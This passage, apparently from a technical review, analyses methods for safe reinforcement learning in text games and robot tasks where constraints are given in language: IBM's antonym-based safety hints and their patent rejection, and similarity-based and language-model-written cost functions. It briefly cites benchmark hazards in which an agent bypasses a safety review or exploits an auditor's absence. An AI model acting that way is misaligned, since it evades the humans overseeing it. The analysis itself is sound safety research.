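which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The claims require closeness within a threshold but specify neither the measure nor the threshold. The stove's "on" matches the node "on" exactly. If the game described the stove as "lit", the program would have to rely on "lit" being close enough to "on".

When it finds a match, the program looks up an antonym and reduces it to its lemma, the base form found in a dictionary. For a stove that is "on", the antonym is "off", which is already in its base form. For a fridge that is "open", the antonym is "closed" and the lemma is "close", so this step can turn the description of a state into a command. The program then uses the lemma to build a hint, such as "turn off stove" or "close fridge". The source of the verb "turn" isn't explained in the claims, but it could be part of a template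 or of a command that the game accepts.

### Which word to reverse

In claim 6, the program takes the antonym of the word in the graph, while in claim 13 it takes the antonym of the entity's own attribute. If the match is perfect, the two words are the same and the choice makes no difference, but if it is imperfect, the choice can determine whether the hint is safe.

Matching by word vectors is likely to confuse some opposites. Word vectors usually reflect the sentences in which a word occurs, and people write "turn the stove on" and "turn the stove off" in much the same contexts. The vectors for "on" and "off" can therefore be close together, so a simple closeness test could match a stove that is off to the node "on". In *Learning Antonyms with Paraphrases and a Morphology-Aware Neural Network*, Rajana, Callison-Burch and colleagues treat distinguishing antonyms from other related words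 as a task that needs its own model.

The table applies both versions to the stove.

| Stove's attribute | Matching word in the graph | Hint if the program reverses the graph's word | Hint if it reverses the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | turn off stove | turn off stove |
| lit | on | turn off stove | "unlit", which may match no command |
| off | on | turn off stove | turn on stove |
| on | off | turn on stove | turn off stove |
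| off | off | turn on stove | turn on stove |

If the graph contains only unsafe states, reversing the graph's word is the better choice. It handles "lit" correctly, and when a cold stove is mistaken for a hot one, the hint is only to turn off a stove that is already off. Reversing the attribute would produce a hint to light the stove. But a graph of expected safe interactions may well contain "off" as the state a stove should be in. Then a stove that is off matches that node exactly, and both versions produce a hint to turn it on.

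A designer could avoid this by marking which nodes are hazards and comparing attributes only with those. But whoever marks the hazards could also record a remedy for each one, so the antonym step would save work only for hazards recorded without a remedy.

### From the hint to a command

The program then compares the hint with the actions available in the current state. Claim 7 covers a list of all the available actions that are close in meaning to the hint, and claim 14 covers using this closeness to produce an action command. The result is a corrective command that the agent can carry out.

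The match could, for example, be based on shared words. Each phrase is represented as a vector with a 1 for every word it contains, and the vectors are compared using the similarity formula above. The hint "turn off stove" has a similarity of 1 with the identical command, 0.67 with "turn off lamp" and 0 with "leave kitchen". A threshold of 0.6 would also put "turn off lamp" on the list, and the agent might turn off the lamp and leave the stove on. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude "turn off lamp", but it would also exclude "switch off stove", which is the right action in different words and also scores 0.67.

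An agent can use word vectors trained on a large body of text to match "switch" with "turn", which means the same thing here. Fulda, Ricks and colleagues trained such vectors on Wikipedia and used them to find actions that suit the objects in a text-only environment. This improved their agent's performance in most cases, although each learning step took more computation. They wanted to help the agent avoid futile actions, where a mistake wastes a move, but a mistake in matching a safety hint could leave the hazard in place or create a new one.

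The claims leave the final choice to the agent, which uses the hint and the cost "to determine an action to take". The corrective command is therefore a recommendation, and the system is not a shield. A correct recommendation may also be harder to act on than to produce. Torres-Fonseca's *SafetyALFRED* reports that eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families were much better at identifying six categories of kitchen hazard in answer to questions than at reducing them when planning actions. The models had no hazard graph, so the result doesn't measure IBM's method, but it is a reason to test whether the stove ends up off as well as whether the hint is right.

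### A cost that changes with the state

The hints also feed what the claims call a dynamic constraint cost function. "Dynamic" fits a cost that depends on the current hints, so that leaving the kitchen costs something while the stove is on and nothing once it is off. Neither the claims nor the abstract of IBM's research paper gives a formula for it. The simplest formula that fits the description would be

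c(s, a) = 1 if there is a hint in state s and action a doesn't match it, and 0 otherwise.

This formula is an illustration and does not come from IBM. In the stove game at λ = 3, with the stove on, turning it off scores 3, leaving scores 5 − 3 = 2, and waiting scores 0 − 3 = −3, so the agent turns it off. The hint then disappears, every penalty returns to 0, and leaving scores the full 5.

The formula fails when the remedy takes more than one step. Suppose the agent is at the door, three steps from the stove, and hints apply only to the room the agent is in. None of the three steps matches "turn off stove", so each costs 1. Without discounting, walking over and turning off the stove scores 3 − 3λ, while leaving scores 5 − λ. Leaving therefore scores higher for every λ ≥ 0, and the gap grows with λ. If the cost exceeded the budget, the update rule would raise λ and make the agent favour leaving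 even more.

Penalising the agent only for leaving while the hint is active would solve this. Walking to the stove would carry no penalty, and any λ above 2 would make the agent turn the stove off. This version also follows Li and Shi's rule against penalising omissions. However, the program would need to be told that leaving a lit stove makes it dangerous. The hint "turn off stove" doesn't include this, but an edge such as "unsafe when left" could. How well the method works therefore depends heavily on a formula that the claims don't specify.

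Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that the application's title seems to refer to, has its own way of making costs depend on the situation. As OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation of a software library, explains, CPO can replace the original cost C with

C⁺(s, a, s') = C(s, a, s') + Δ(s, a, s'),

where Δ is the probability, according to a learned model, that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. An agent walking towards the door with the stove on would then incur some cost before it left, and walking back to the stove would lower the cost. The model has to learn these probabilities from the agent's experience, so early in training they may be wrong. A hint-based cost can apply from the first episode, but the antonym alone carries no information about what is likely to happen next.

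If the graph has no entry for the stove, the program produces no hint, and the hint-based cost is 0, as it is after any grounding mistake.

### Two meanings of "line search"

Claim 2 adds that the agent "performs a line search governed by the safety hints and constraint cost". In CPO, a line search controls the size of a policy update. The algorithm calculates the direction and size of a step in the policy's parameters that should raise the reward while keeping the cost within its limit. Because the calculation is approximate, the full step may break the limit, so the algorithm tests the step and shortens it until it passes.

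OmniSafe's code applies three tests to a policy that starts within its budget. The estimated reward must not fall. The estimated cost must not rise by more than the unused part of the budget,

max(0, d − J_C(π_k)).

The KL divergence between the old and new policies must also stay below 1.5 times its target. All the estimates come from data the old policy has already collected, so the agent doesn't have to run a candidate policy to test it.

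In the stove game, suppose the probability p of leaving a lit stove is 0.4, the budget is 0.5, and an inaccurate estimate leads the algorithm to propose raising p to 0.6. This step fails because it would raise the cost by 0.2 when only 0.1 of the budget is unused. If the algorithm halves the step after each failure, it next tries p = 0.5, which passes because the cost then equals the budget.

The examiner interpreted the claim differently. He compared it with an earlier patent application by Mannor and others, in which a program searches through predicted future states and actions. Such a program can choose an action that looks worse now if it leads to a better result later. In the kitchen, it would compare "turn off the stove, then leave" with "leave", and might find the longer sequence better overall.

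The two procedures would protect the agent differently. CPO's line search works during training and limits only the average cost. Looking ahead at each decision could stop the agent from walking out on a particular visit, but it needs a model that predicts the results of actions. The application's title supports the CPO meaning, while the claim's wording, that the search serves to determine an action, is closer to the examiner's. The CPO meaning seems more likely. Under that meaning, the search would adjust the policy, which would then choose the action.

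After the action, the system updates the textual model and the agent. If the agent has turned off the stove, off(stove) replaces on(stove), and the next round of matching should find no hazard. If the command failed because the knob was stuck, on(stove) must stay in the model, or the hint will disappear while the stove is still lit. Safety therefore depends as much on the update as on the graph. Outside TextWorld, a program may have to infer the facts from a room's description.

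### When the opposite is not safer

The antonym rule assumes that an unsafe attribute has an opposite, that the opposite is safer, and that the agent has an action that produces it. These assumptions hold for a stove that is on, but not for many other household hazards.

Some attributes, such as "leaking" for a pipe, have no everyday antonym that suggests what to do. The remedy may be to close a valve in another room, which can't be derived from the word "leaking". Other hazards come from a combination of things, such as a towel on a hot stove, where each is harmless alone. The graph could have an edge for that combination, but reversing "hot" or "dry" won't produce "move towel".

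Even the definition of an antonym can cause errors. The National Library of Medicine's *LexAntonyms* notes that linguists have proposed many definitions and uses one that includes words with "opposite or contrasting meanings". "On" and "off" are true alternatives because a switch is either one or the other, but "hot" contrasts with both "cold" and "cool". Only "cool" is also a verb, so the hint for a pan of burning oil would be "cool pan". The closest available command might be "pour water on pan", which spreads the fire.

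Another fault arises because Claim 5 tests whether an attribute is close to any node or edge in the graph, not just to those connected with the same entity. A graph of safety knowledge would surely include a smoke alarm. When the alarm is "on", that attribute matches the node somebody added for the stove, and the program produces the hint "turn off alarm". If the agent obeys, the kitchen loses its fire warning. Comparing an attribute only with nodes linked to the same entity would prevent this mistake, but the program would then miss hazards for which the graph has no direct link. It could miss many, since ConceptNet had a direct link for few of the pairs that TextWorld Commonsense required.

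The program also can't produce a hint for a hazard that nobody put in the graph. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes several hazards that a list of objects and attributes would probably miss, because they depend on what an action does or who is watching. In a database task, the hidden danger is irreversibly replacing the database's structure. In other tasks, it is bypassing a safety review or taking advantage of an auditor's absence. Once the agent has made an irreversible change, the program has no opposite action to recommend.

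That paper derives written rules from warnings that carry a single bit, danger or no danger. Under one rule for a grid world, the agent treats certain cells as walls and takes a longer safe route even when a shorter one near those cells appears to offer more reward. Such rules can cover hazards that the designer didn't list. However, something must first recognise the danger and send the warning, whereas a complete graph could help on the first visit. The grid-world rule also makes the agent widen the area it avoids after any warning, which could eventually leave it with no route.

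### What IBM reported

The abstract of IBM's paper on dynamic safety hints reports that agents with hints performed better on safety-based games than agents without them. It gives no scores and doesn't identify the games, the learning algorithm or the number of training runs. It also doesn't specify whether "better" means more points, fewer violations or both.

A hint can raise an agent's score without making the agent safer. If a game gives a point for turning off the stove, the hint "turn off stove" is part of the solution. In *TextQuests*, most of the models that got further with hint booklets also did more harm. IBM's hints are about safety, so they are more likely to reduce harm than a general guide to the game, but confirming that they do would require counting violations.

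If the same people wrote the games' hazards and the graph, the graph may contain the answers. A harder test would use hazards from a separate source, or leave some of the games' hazards out of the graph. Murugesan and colleagues kept their games' answers separate from ConceptNet, and adding ConceptNet sometimes lowered the score.

The abstract doesn't mention a constraint cost or a line search either, so its result is evidence only for the hints. To test whether the rest of the patent application's system helps, researchers would have to compare an agent that only observes the hints with one that also incurs the constraint cost. They would also need an agent with an ordinary fixed cost, because a CMDP can reduce violations without any hints.

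### The patent examiner's objections

Trea's list of one inventor's patents, *Lan Ngoc Hoang*, gives the application's publication date as 6 February 2025 and its publication number as 20250045593. On 9 March 2026, the US patent office mailed a non-final rejection of all 20 claims, which an applicant can answer with arguments or changes to the claims.

The examiner, Marc Somers, rejected the claims partly on the ground that they cover an abstract idea. He considered most of the steps to be things a person could do mentally, and the rest to be routine uses of a computer. He compared the hint generator to "perception checks in tabletop role-playing games", in which a player finds out whether a character notices a danger. He also rejected claims 8 to 14 because they describe software alone, which is not a category that US law allows a patent to cover.

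The other ground was obviousness, meaning that a skilled person could have arrived at the invention by combining earlier work. For every claim, the examiner cited IBM's own SCERL benchmark and the paper on language constraints by Yang and colleagues. For most, he added TextWorld Commonsense, by Murugesan and colleagues, or one or more earlier patent applications by Mannor, Chaudhury, Tian and their co-inventors.

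| Part of the system | Claims | Added to SCERL and Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, cost, choice of action and updates | 1, 3 | Nothing |
| Line search | 2 | Mannor |
| Safety concept net and complete system | 4, 8–11, 15–17 | Murugesan and colleagues |
| Closeness test and matching actions | 5, 7, 12, 14, 18, 20 | Murugesan and colleagues, Chaudhury |
| Antonyms | 6, 13, 19 | Murugesan and colleagues, Chaudhury, Tian |

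Parts of this comparison are open to dispute. The examiner treated the map of forbidden cells in Yang and colleagues' agent as a kind of safety hint, but that map marks where the hazards are, whereas IBM's hint recommends what to do about them. On the line search, IBM could argue that Mannor's search over future actions is different from shortening a policy update. That argument would be weak, because CPO shortened its updates this way years before IBM filed.

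The examiner combined five documents against the antonym claims, more than for any other claims. By the examiner's account, Tian's application uses antonyms and base forms to analyse text, not to find a remedy for a hazard. Turning a hazard's attribute into its opposite may therefore be the most original part of IBM's method, but it could also produce a hint to switch off a smoke alarm.

The examiner also raised smaller points, including a web link in the description, incomplete references and a semicolon in claim 8 that should be a colon. IBM requested an interview with him on 27 May 2026, the latest step listed in the Prosecution Insights record dated 29 May 2026.

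## Learning the cost from the text of a constraint

IBM's program compares single words from the current state with a graph of hazards that somebody has to build. Lou and colleagues' program needs no graph. It compares a description of what the agent is doing with the text of the constraint, and assigns a cost if the two are close enough in meaning. Nobody has to write a cost function for the constraint or label the cells it makes unsafe.

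### From similar wording to a cost

The method uses two pretrained language models. GPT-3.5 first shortens the constraint, because people often state rules at length or indirectly. For example, the constraint "Lava and grass are safe, but water will damage you", from a list by Wang and colleagues, mentions lava without forbidding it. A good short version, such as "avoid water", omits lava.

A separate program uses templates to describe the agent's latest observation and action in words. A version of BERT, a language model that represents text as vectors, then converts the short constraint into a vector h_c and the description into a vector h_o. The predicted cost is

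ĉ = 1 if sim(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise.

Here sim is cosine similarity, as in the word comparisons above, and T is a threshold. Lou and colleagues set T to 0.4 for HazardWorld and 0.55 for a robot task. Training otherwise uses the usual Lagrangian method, with ĉ in place of the true cost. The policy network also receives h_c, so it can take the constraint into account.

BERT needs some extra training, because "avoid lava" and "avoid water" are similar sentences that forbid different things. Lou and colleagues gave it pairs of constraints and minimised

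½ (Y − sim(h_1, h_2))²,

where Y is 1 if both constraints forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. If "avoid lava" and "avoid water" have a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.18, and training pushes their vectors apart. Ten rounds with 128 pairs each raised recall, the share of true violations that the program detected, from 86.6% to 98.0%. Precision, the share of detected violations that were real, rose from 87.4% to 89.8%, so about one in ten was still a false alarm.

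The main experiment compared this agent, which learned from predicted costs, with agents that learned from the true cost, on two HazardWorld maps and three levels of the robot task. Judged by the true cost, it was about as safe as the others, and safer in some tasks, even though predicted costs can't be more accurate than the true cost. Lou and colleagues suggest that their program also penalises risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, so the agent keeps further from the hazard.

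This kind of error helps only if the agent has room to keep away from the hazard. One HazardWorld map is all lava except for a single winding path, and there the agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the shortened constraints and 6.8 with the original ones. Lou and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had violated the constraint. GPT-3.5's answers led to the lowest reward and the highest cost. GPT-4 missed few violations, but the agent still did worse than with the similarity score. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so this ranking may not hold for current models.

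Lou and colleagues say that they need no ground-truth cost at any stage. The policy is trained without one, but the templates already contain much of the same information. A program that writes "the agent is in the lava" must already detect when the agent is standing in lava, and a cost function for "avoid lava" then takes one more line of code. With the language models, nobody has to write that line for every new sentence, which is useful if people phrase their constraints freely, but a program that recognises lava is still needed.

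### Near the lava and in the lava

Both sentences in every pair are constraints, so the extra training teaches BERT which hazard a constraint is about, but not how to distinguish a violation from a near miss. Suppose the constraint "do not step in the lava" has a similarity of 0.7 to "the agent is in the lava" and 0.6 to "the agent is near the lava". With T = 0.4, both situations get a cost of 1. The similarities are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values.

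A threshold of 0.65 would separate them. But if the constraint were "stay two steps away from the lava", being near the lava would be a violation, and a similarity of 0.6 would fall below the threshold. The right threshold depends on the constraint, but Lou and colleagues use a single threshold for each environment.

On the single-path map, the agent is always near lava. If being near lava always had the same cost as being in it, the agent would have no reason to stay on the path. The low number of violations there suggests that the program could usually distinguish the two situations, or that the templates didn't mention lava beside the agent.

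Similarity mostly measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, but a violation often depends on a small word such as "in", "near" or "not". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except for two added words, had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), cosine similarity poorly matched how people sorted 30 spatial prepositions.

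Negation is especially awkward because most constraints are prohibitions. "The agent is not in the lava" shares more of its wording with "do not step in the lava" than "the agent is in the lava" does, so a description of an agent that obeys the rule could get the higher score. The templates have to avoid naming any hazard that isn't there.

The vectors may still contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that compare text with images, adding "not" to a phrase changed its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. It concludes that these models represent negation and that the failure comes from the similarity score. Likewise, a learned transformation of the vectors matched people's sorting of prepositions much better than plain similarity did. Better results may therefore require either a second check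 alongside the similarity score or a model trained specifically on violations.

### Asking whether the agent broke the rule

Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lou's, added a second check in a method called SMALL, which also extends the approach to several agents. A language model receives the constraint and a description of agent i's situation, and answers whether the agent has violated the constraint. The flag v_i is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the predicted cost is

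ĉ_i = v_i · max(0, s_i),

where s_i is a score that rises with the similarity between the constraint and the description. In the lava example, being near the lava now costs 0 if the language model answers correctly, and being in it costs 0.7.

Multiplying by the similarity has side effects. If an oddly worded constraint has a similarity of only 0.2 to the situation it forbids, each violation adds 0.2 to the cost, and a budget of 1 allows five violations instead of one. The similarity also does not reflect how serious a violation is. In one of the paper's driving tasks, the true cost is 5 for a crash and 1 for breaking a traffic rule, but nothing makes the similarity for a crash five times as high. Using the flag alone would give every violation the same cost, but the paper reports no test of this.

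The agents share one reward, and training maximises that reward minus λ times the sum of their predicted costs. The budget therefore applies to the whole team, so one agent's low predicted costs can offset another's violations.

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on their own benchmark, LaMaSafe, which has three environments. In the first, agents look for balls on a grid with lava, water and grass. In the second, simulated robots move to target locations while avoiding obstacles and each other. The third is a motorway with five learning cars and five others, where the constraints are four rules from the UK's Highway Code. The table gives results for two ant-shaped robots on the easiest level. Cost is the number of true violations.

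| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm without predicted costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no flag | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL without the language model | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| SMALL without extra training for BERT | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| SMALL with unprocessed descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SMALL with random vectors for the constraints | 13.9 | 34.5 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters for a small loss of reward. Without the flag, the cost was about the same, given the variation between runs, but the reward fell by more than half, so the flag's main benefit was to remove false alarms that kept the robots from their targets. Removing the language model altogether had a different effect, perhaps because that also left the constraints unshortened.

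On the motorway, SMALL reduced violations of all four rules, but in some cases it lost 10–15% of the reward. The standard algorithm is a weak comparison, however, because it receives the constraint but no cost for violating it. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also compared SMALL with agents trained on the true cost, in a task with four robots. SMALL was usually as good or slightly worse, and occasionally better. Wang and colleagues suggest that SMALL may sometimes treat risky but rewarding actions as acceptable. Lou and colleagues had attributed their good results to the opposite error, and neither group tested its explanation.

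The random vectors raised the cost above that of the standard algorithm, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that SMALL understands the constraints. That evidence is weakened by the fact that the constraints in this task all have the same meaning. The 2024 version contains the same main result and lists 86 constraints for the robots. Fifty are plain instructions to avoid blue circles, and the rest are riddles such as "Avoid the whispers of the ocean trapped on land". All 86 also forbid collisions. A robot could therefore obey every constraint without reading it, by always avoiding blue circles and other robots.

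The 83 constraints listed for the grid have the same weakness. They all allow lava and grass and forbid water and collisions. One of the grid's maps is filled with lava except for a single safe path, but these constraints allow the agents to walk through the lava.

The grid's templates could also mislead the language model. An agent in lava gets the description "Agent is on a lava tile. Hazard detected!", even when the constraint allows lava. An agent beside lava gets "Hazard nearby!", which could lead the model to a wrong answer. None of the four listed templates mentions another agent. If these were the only templates, the program couldn't have detected a collision on the grid, although every constraint forbids collisions.

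Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their templates are hand-made and would break if the observation format changed. They also note that SMALL doesn't eliminate violations, and suggest combining it with a shield.

### Rules about order and totals

Some constraints, such as HazardWorld's sequential ones, also depend on earlier events. Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the description "the agent is on grass" is the same before and after the agent touches lava, so a program that uses only this description must be wrong in one of the two cases. The same problem arises when damage adds up. An agent that starts with 20 health points and loses 3 for each step on lava survives six steps and dies on the seventh.

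Omi and colleagues handled such rules with a state machine, but somebody has to decide in advance what the machine should track. Dong and colleagues train a model, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), to work this out from examples. At each step t, a transformer network summarises the trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions so far, as a vector H_t. BERT turns the constraint into a vector L. The score s_t is the cosine similarity of H_t and L, multiplied by a learned scale factor.

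To collect training examples, Dong and colleagues let an agent act at random and used a template-based program to describe its trajectories as constraints. Each trajectory in a training pair ends at the step that violates its constraint. Training compares every trajectory in a batch with every constraint in the batch, raising the pair's score if the trajectory violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. A trajectory can violate several constraints, so the training targets allow more than one match.

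This is called contrastive training. Lou and colleagues also used a form of it, but they trained on pairs of constraints, so a high similarity meant that two sentences forbade the same thing. Dong and colleagues pair constraints with behaviour, so a high similarity means that the behaviour breaks the rule.

A second loss compares the steps within one trajectory. It first converts their scores into shares that add up to 1,

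p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

and then minimises

−(1/T) [ Σ_{t<T} log(1 − p_t) + log p_T ],

where T is now the number of the step that violates the constraint. The loss is small when that step has nearly all of the share. Suppose the agent walks up to some lava in two steps and enters it on the third. If all three scores are 1, each share is a third and the loss is 0.64. If the scores are 1, 1 and 3, the last share is 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.15.

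An agent is nearly always beside the lava just before it steps in, so this loss uses being near the lava as an example of what doesn't yet count as a violation. BERT's training in the other methods lacked such examples. On test data, TTCT detected 98% of violations. Its precision was 81%, so about one in five detections was still a false alarm.

### Dividing the cost among steps

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a violation ends the episode, so the true cost is a single 1 at the last step. An agent that steps on grass after touching lava gets no cost for touching the lava, although that is what made the grass dangerous. TTCT therefore also assigns smaller costs to earlier steps:

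ĉ_t = 1 if s_t ≥ β, and sigmoid(F(e_t H_t, L)) otherwise.

Here β is a threshold, F is a layer of a neural network, and the sigmoid function turns any value into a number between 0 and 1. The weight e_t = sigmoid(s_t) gives more influence to steps where the trajectory is closer to breaking the constraint. During training, the costs before the violation have to add up to a total that another layer predicts from the constraint alone.

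That requirement doesn't determine which steps get the cost. If the total is 0.4 and there are four earlier steps, costs of 0.1 each satisfy it, and so do 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. A sensible division has to come from what the vectors H_t already contain.

The division looks sensible in the three examples that Dong and colleagues present. Under the rule about lava and grass, steps on lava got relatively high costs, and small costs increased as the agent approached the grass. Under a rule that took 3 health points for lava and 2 for grass, steps on lava got higher costs than steps on grass. TTCT can therefore assign a small cost near a hazard and a cost of 1 for a violation, which warns the agent earlier than a yes-or-no signal would.

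However, a sigmoid is never exactly 0, so even an episode without violations builds up some cost. The redistribution method for recorded episodes kept each episode's total unchanged, but TTCT adds to it. A budget of 0.1 on TTCT's costs therefore no longer means one violation in ten episodes.

Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 constraints, covering HazardWorld's three types and sums such as the one with health points. They trained agents with three algorithms on HazardWorld's grid and a robot task. Two of these are CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method that damps the swings in λ, and FOCOPS, which first calculates an ideal policy and then fits the network to it. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

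| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without costs for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Agents trained with TTCT had fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost in all six comparisons, with about the same reward in five and a higher reward in the sixth. Without costs for earlier steps (last column), TTCT did better than the true cost in four cases and worse in two, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from those costs. The true cost was also a weak baseline. In the robot task, an agent that ignored constraints had a violation rate of 0.32, lower than the rates of two of the agents trained on the true cost.

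A fairer test would also spread the true cost over earlier steps. *TraCeS* (2025) learns each step's share of a violation from labels on whole trajectories, without relying on constraint text.

Dong and colleagues note that violations remain, and even the best grid agents broke a rule in 28% of episodes. They also note that TTCT becomes slightly less accurate on very long trajectories. This loss of accuracy matters for rules about order, because the event that makes a later action dangerous may have happened many steps earlier.

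Without further training, TTCT also supplied the costs in a new environment called LavaWall, a grid where a wall of lava with one opening separates the agent from its goal. The agent's violation rate was low and comparable to that of an agent trained on the true cost. But TTCT had already been trained on constraints about lava, so this tests a new layout more than a new constraint. Its test sentences also came from the same templates as its training sentences. The results are therefore weak evidence of how TTCT would handle a rule that no template covers, such as one about a leaking pipe.

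### Inferring a constraint from examples

People can sometimes recognise bad behaviour without being able to state the rule it breaks. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning constraints from text examples of good and bad behaviour. A bad example could be a conversation containing an insult, or a text game in which the player drinks poison. The framework looks for a reward and costs that make the good examples likely and the bad ones unlikely, then uses them to train a policy.

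The experiment is much simpler than the proposal. An agent moves through a 5-by-5 grid, and its only observation is a sentence such as "You are in room (2, 1)". It has to reach the opposite corner without entering a dangerous room. Partway through training, a second room becomes dangerous, as if a fire had spread. The dangerous rooms named in the paper's text don't match those in its diagram.

The learned constraint is a table of 100 numbers, one for each of the four moves in each of the 25 rooms. Each number is the estimated probability that the move is a violation. The training target is 1 for every move in a bad example and 0 for every move in a good one. If a harmless first move occurs in 30 good examples and 10 bad ones, its estimate settles at 0.25. The steps that lead up to the danger are also labelled as violations, so this method too blurs the difference between being near the danger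 and being in it. Chua and colleagues report slightly raised estimates for some harmless moves.

The policy then maximises its reward minus 0.5 times the learned cost. Chua and colleagues ran the experiment with simple tables and with DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives the results after the second room became dangerous.

| Agent | Safe success rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no constraint | 0.189 | 2.588 |
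| Table, learned constraint | 0.231 | 1.523 |
| Table, handwritten constraint | 0.212 | 1.860 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 0.289 | 2.177 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| DistilBERT, handwritten constraint | 0.900 | 0.036 |

The paper defines the last column as the percentage of episodes with a violation, but the values exceed 1 because one episode can contain several violations. With tables, the learned constraint appears to reduce violations, although results varied a lot between trials. Even with a correct handwritten constraint, the agent safely reached the goal in about a fifth of episodes, so the training algorithm was a bigger obstacle than the constraint.

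Chua and colleagues emphasise that DistilBERT had no violations with the learned constraint. But its success rate was 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.400 over ten trials, which fits two trials that always succeeded and eight that never did. An agent that makes no progress can easily avoid one or two rooms, which is the inaction trap Li and Shi describe. With the handwritten constraint, DistilBERT succeeded in 90% of episodes and had about one violation per 28 episodes.

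Somebody, or some program, also has to know which rooms are currently dangerous, because good examples avoid those rooms and bad ones enter them. After the fire spread, the agent received new examples that reflected the change. Despite the paper's title, the learned constraint is a set of 100 numbers, not a sentence. A person could apply "keep out of burning rooms" in any building, but the agent would have to learn its numbers again for each one.

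## Cost functions written by a language model

Chua and colleagues' agent needed examples of bad behaviour, and for many real machines hardly any exist, because people stop a robot before it hits something. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PROCO for this situation. The agent learns offline, from recorded data, and takes no actions of its own until training is over. The recordings may contain few accidents or none, so PROCO also uses a written description of the hazard. A language model turns this description into a short program that calculates the cost, whereas the text-similarity methods compare such a description with each new situation.

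### Safe but infeasible states

A state is infeasible if every policy starting from it eventually breaks the constraint, and feasible otherwise. An infeasible state can still be safe, meaning that it doesn't itself break the constraint. For example, suppose a person stops a robot just before it rolls into a wall. The last recorded state is safe, but it is infeasible because, without the person, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the wall whatever it did.

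Alshiekh and colleagues' program used a model of the water tank to find such states. PROCO has to learn them from recordings. It builds mainly on FISOR, a method from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024).

Let h(s) be negative if state s is safe and positive if it is unsafe. FISOR estimates

V_h(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t),

which is the worst value of h that lies ahead if the agent follows the best possible policy. The state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Zheng and colleagues prefer this to requiring an expected cost of zero, because costs are never negative and a small estimation error can make a safe state look unsafe. V_h can be well below zero, which leaves room for error.

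The program learns the matching value for each action by repeating the update

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min_{a'} Q_h(s', a') }.

For example, let h be −1 for safe states and 1 for unsafe ones, with γ = 0.99. A state from which a violation is unavoidable in exactly 10 steps has a value of −1 + 2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81, so the program classifies it as infeasible. At 69 steps the value drops just below zero, and the program no longer classifies the state as infeasible. Detecting more distant violations requires a γ closer to 1.

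In feasible states, FISOR maximizes reward among actions that keep the agent there. In infeasible states, where some violation is unavoidable, it ignores reward and tries to reduce the violations.

Without recorded accidents, h is −1 everywhere, so the update also returns −1 everywhere and even the state just before the wall looks feasible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that also depends on such records. It learns to separate feasible from infeasible states using recordings that include unsafe trajectories and their costs.

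### Writing and checking the cost function

PROCO gives a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments) descriptions of the safety rule and the numbers in the agent's observation. It instructs the model to write a Python function that is "a little more conservative" than the rule and returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones.

The program then checks that the function flags every sample in an unsafe set of at most 100 transitions, and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the function fails either check, the program sends the result to the language model, which writes a new version, up to a limit of ten queries. If no version passes, the program keeps the one that flags the most unsafe samples and comes closest to the 10% to 30% range on safe data.

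In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch pillars. Its sensors give a reading of (3 − d)/3 for an object d metres away, so the language model had to convert distances into readings. It wrote three versions:

| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | Flagged 2% of safe data, too few |
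| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | Flagged 40%, too many |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Kept |

The unsafe samples exposed a different problem with a walking robot that had a speed limit of 2.3415. The first function used a 5% margin, flagging any speed above 95% of the limit, but still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The observation gives the speed at the end of a step, and the robot may have been faster during the step. The wording of the rule doesn't indicate how large a margin is needed. In testing, a margin of 10% missed one sample, and 15% caught them all.

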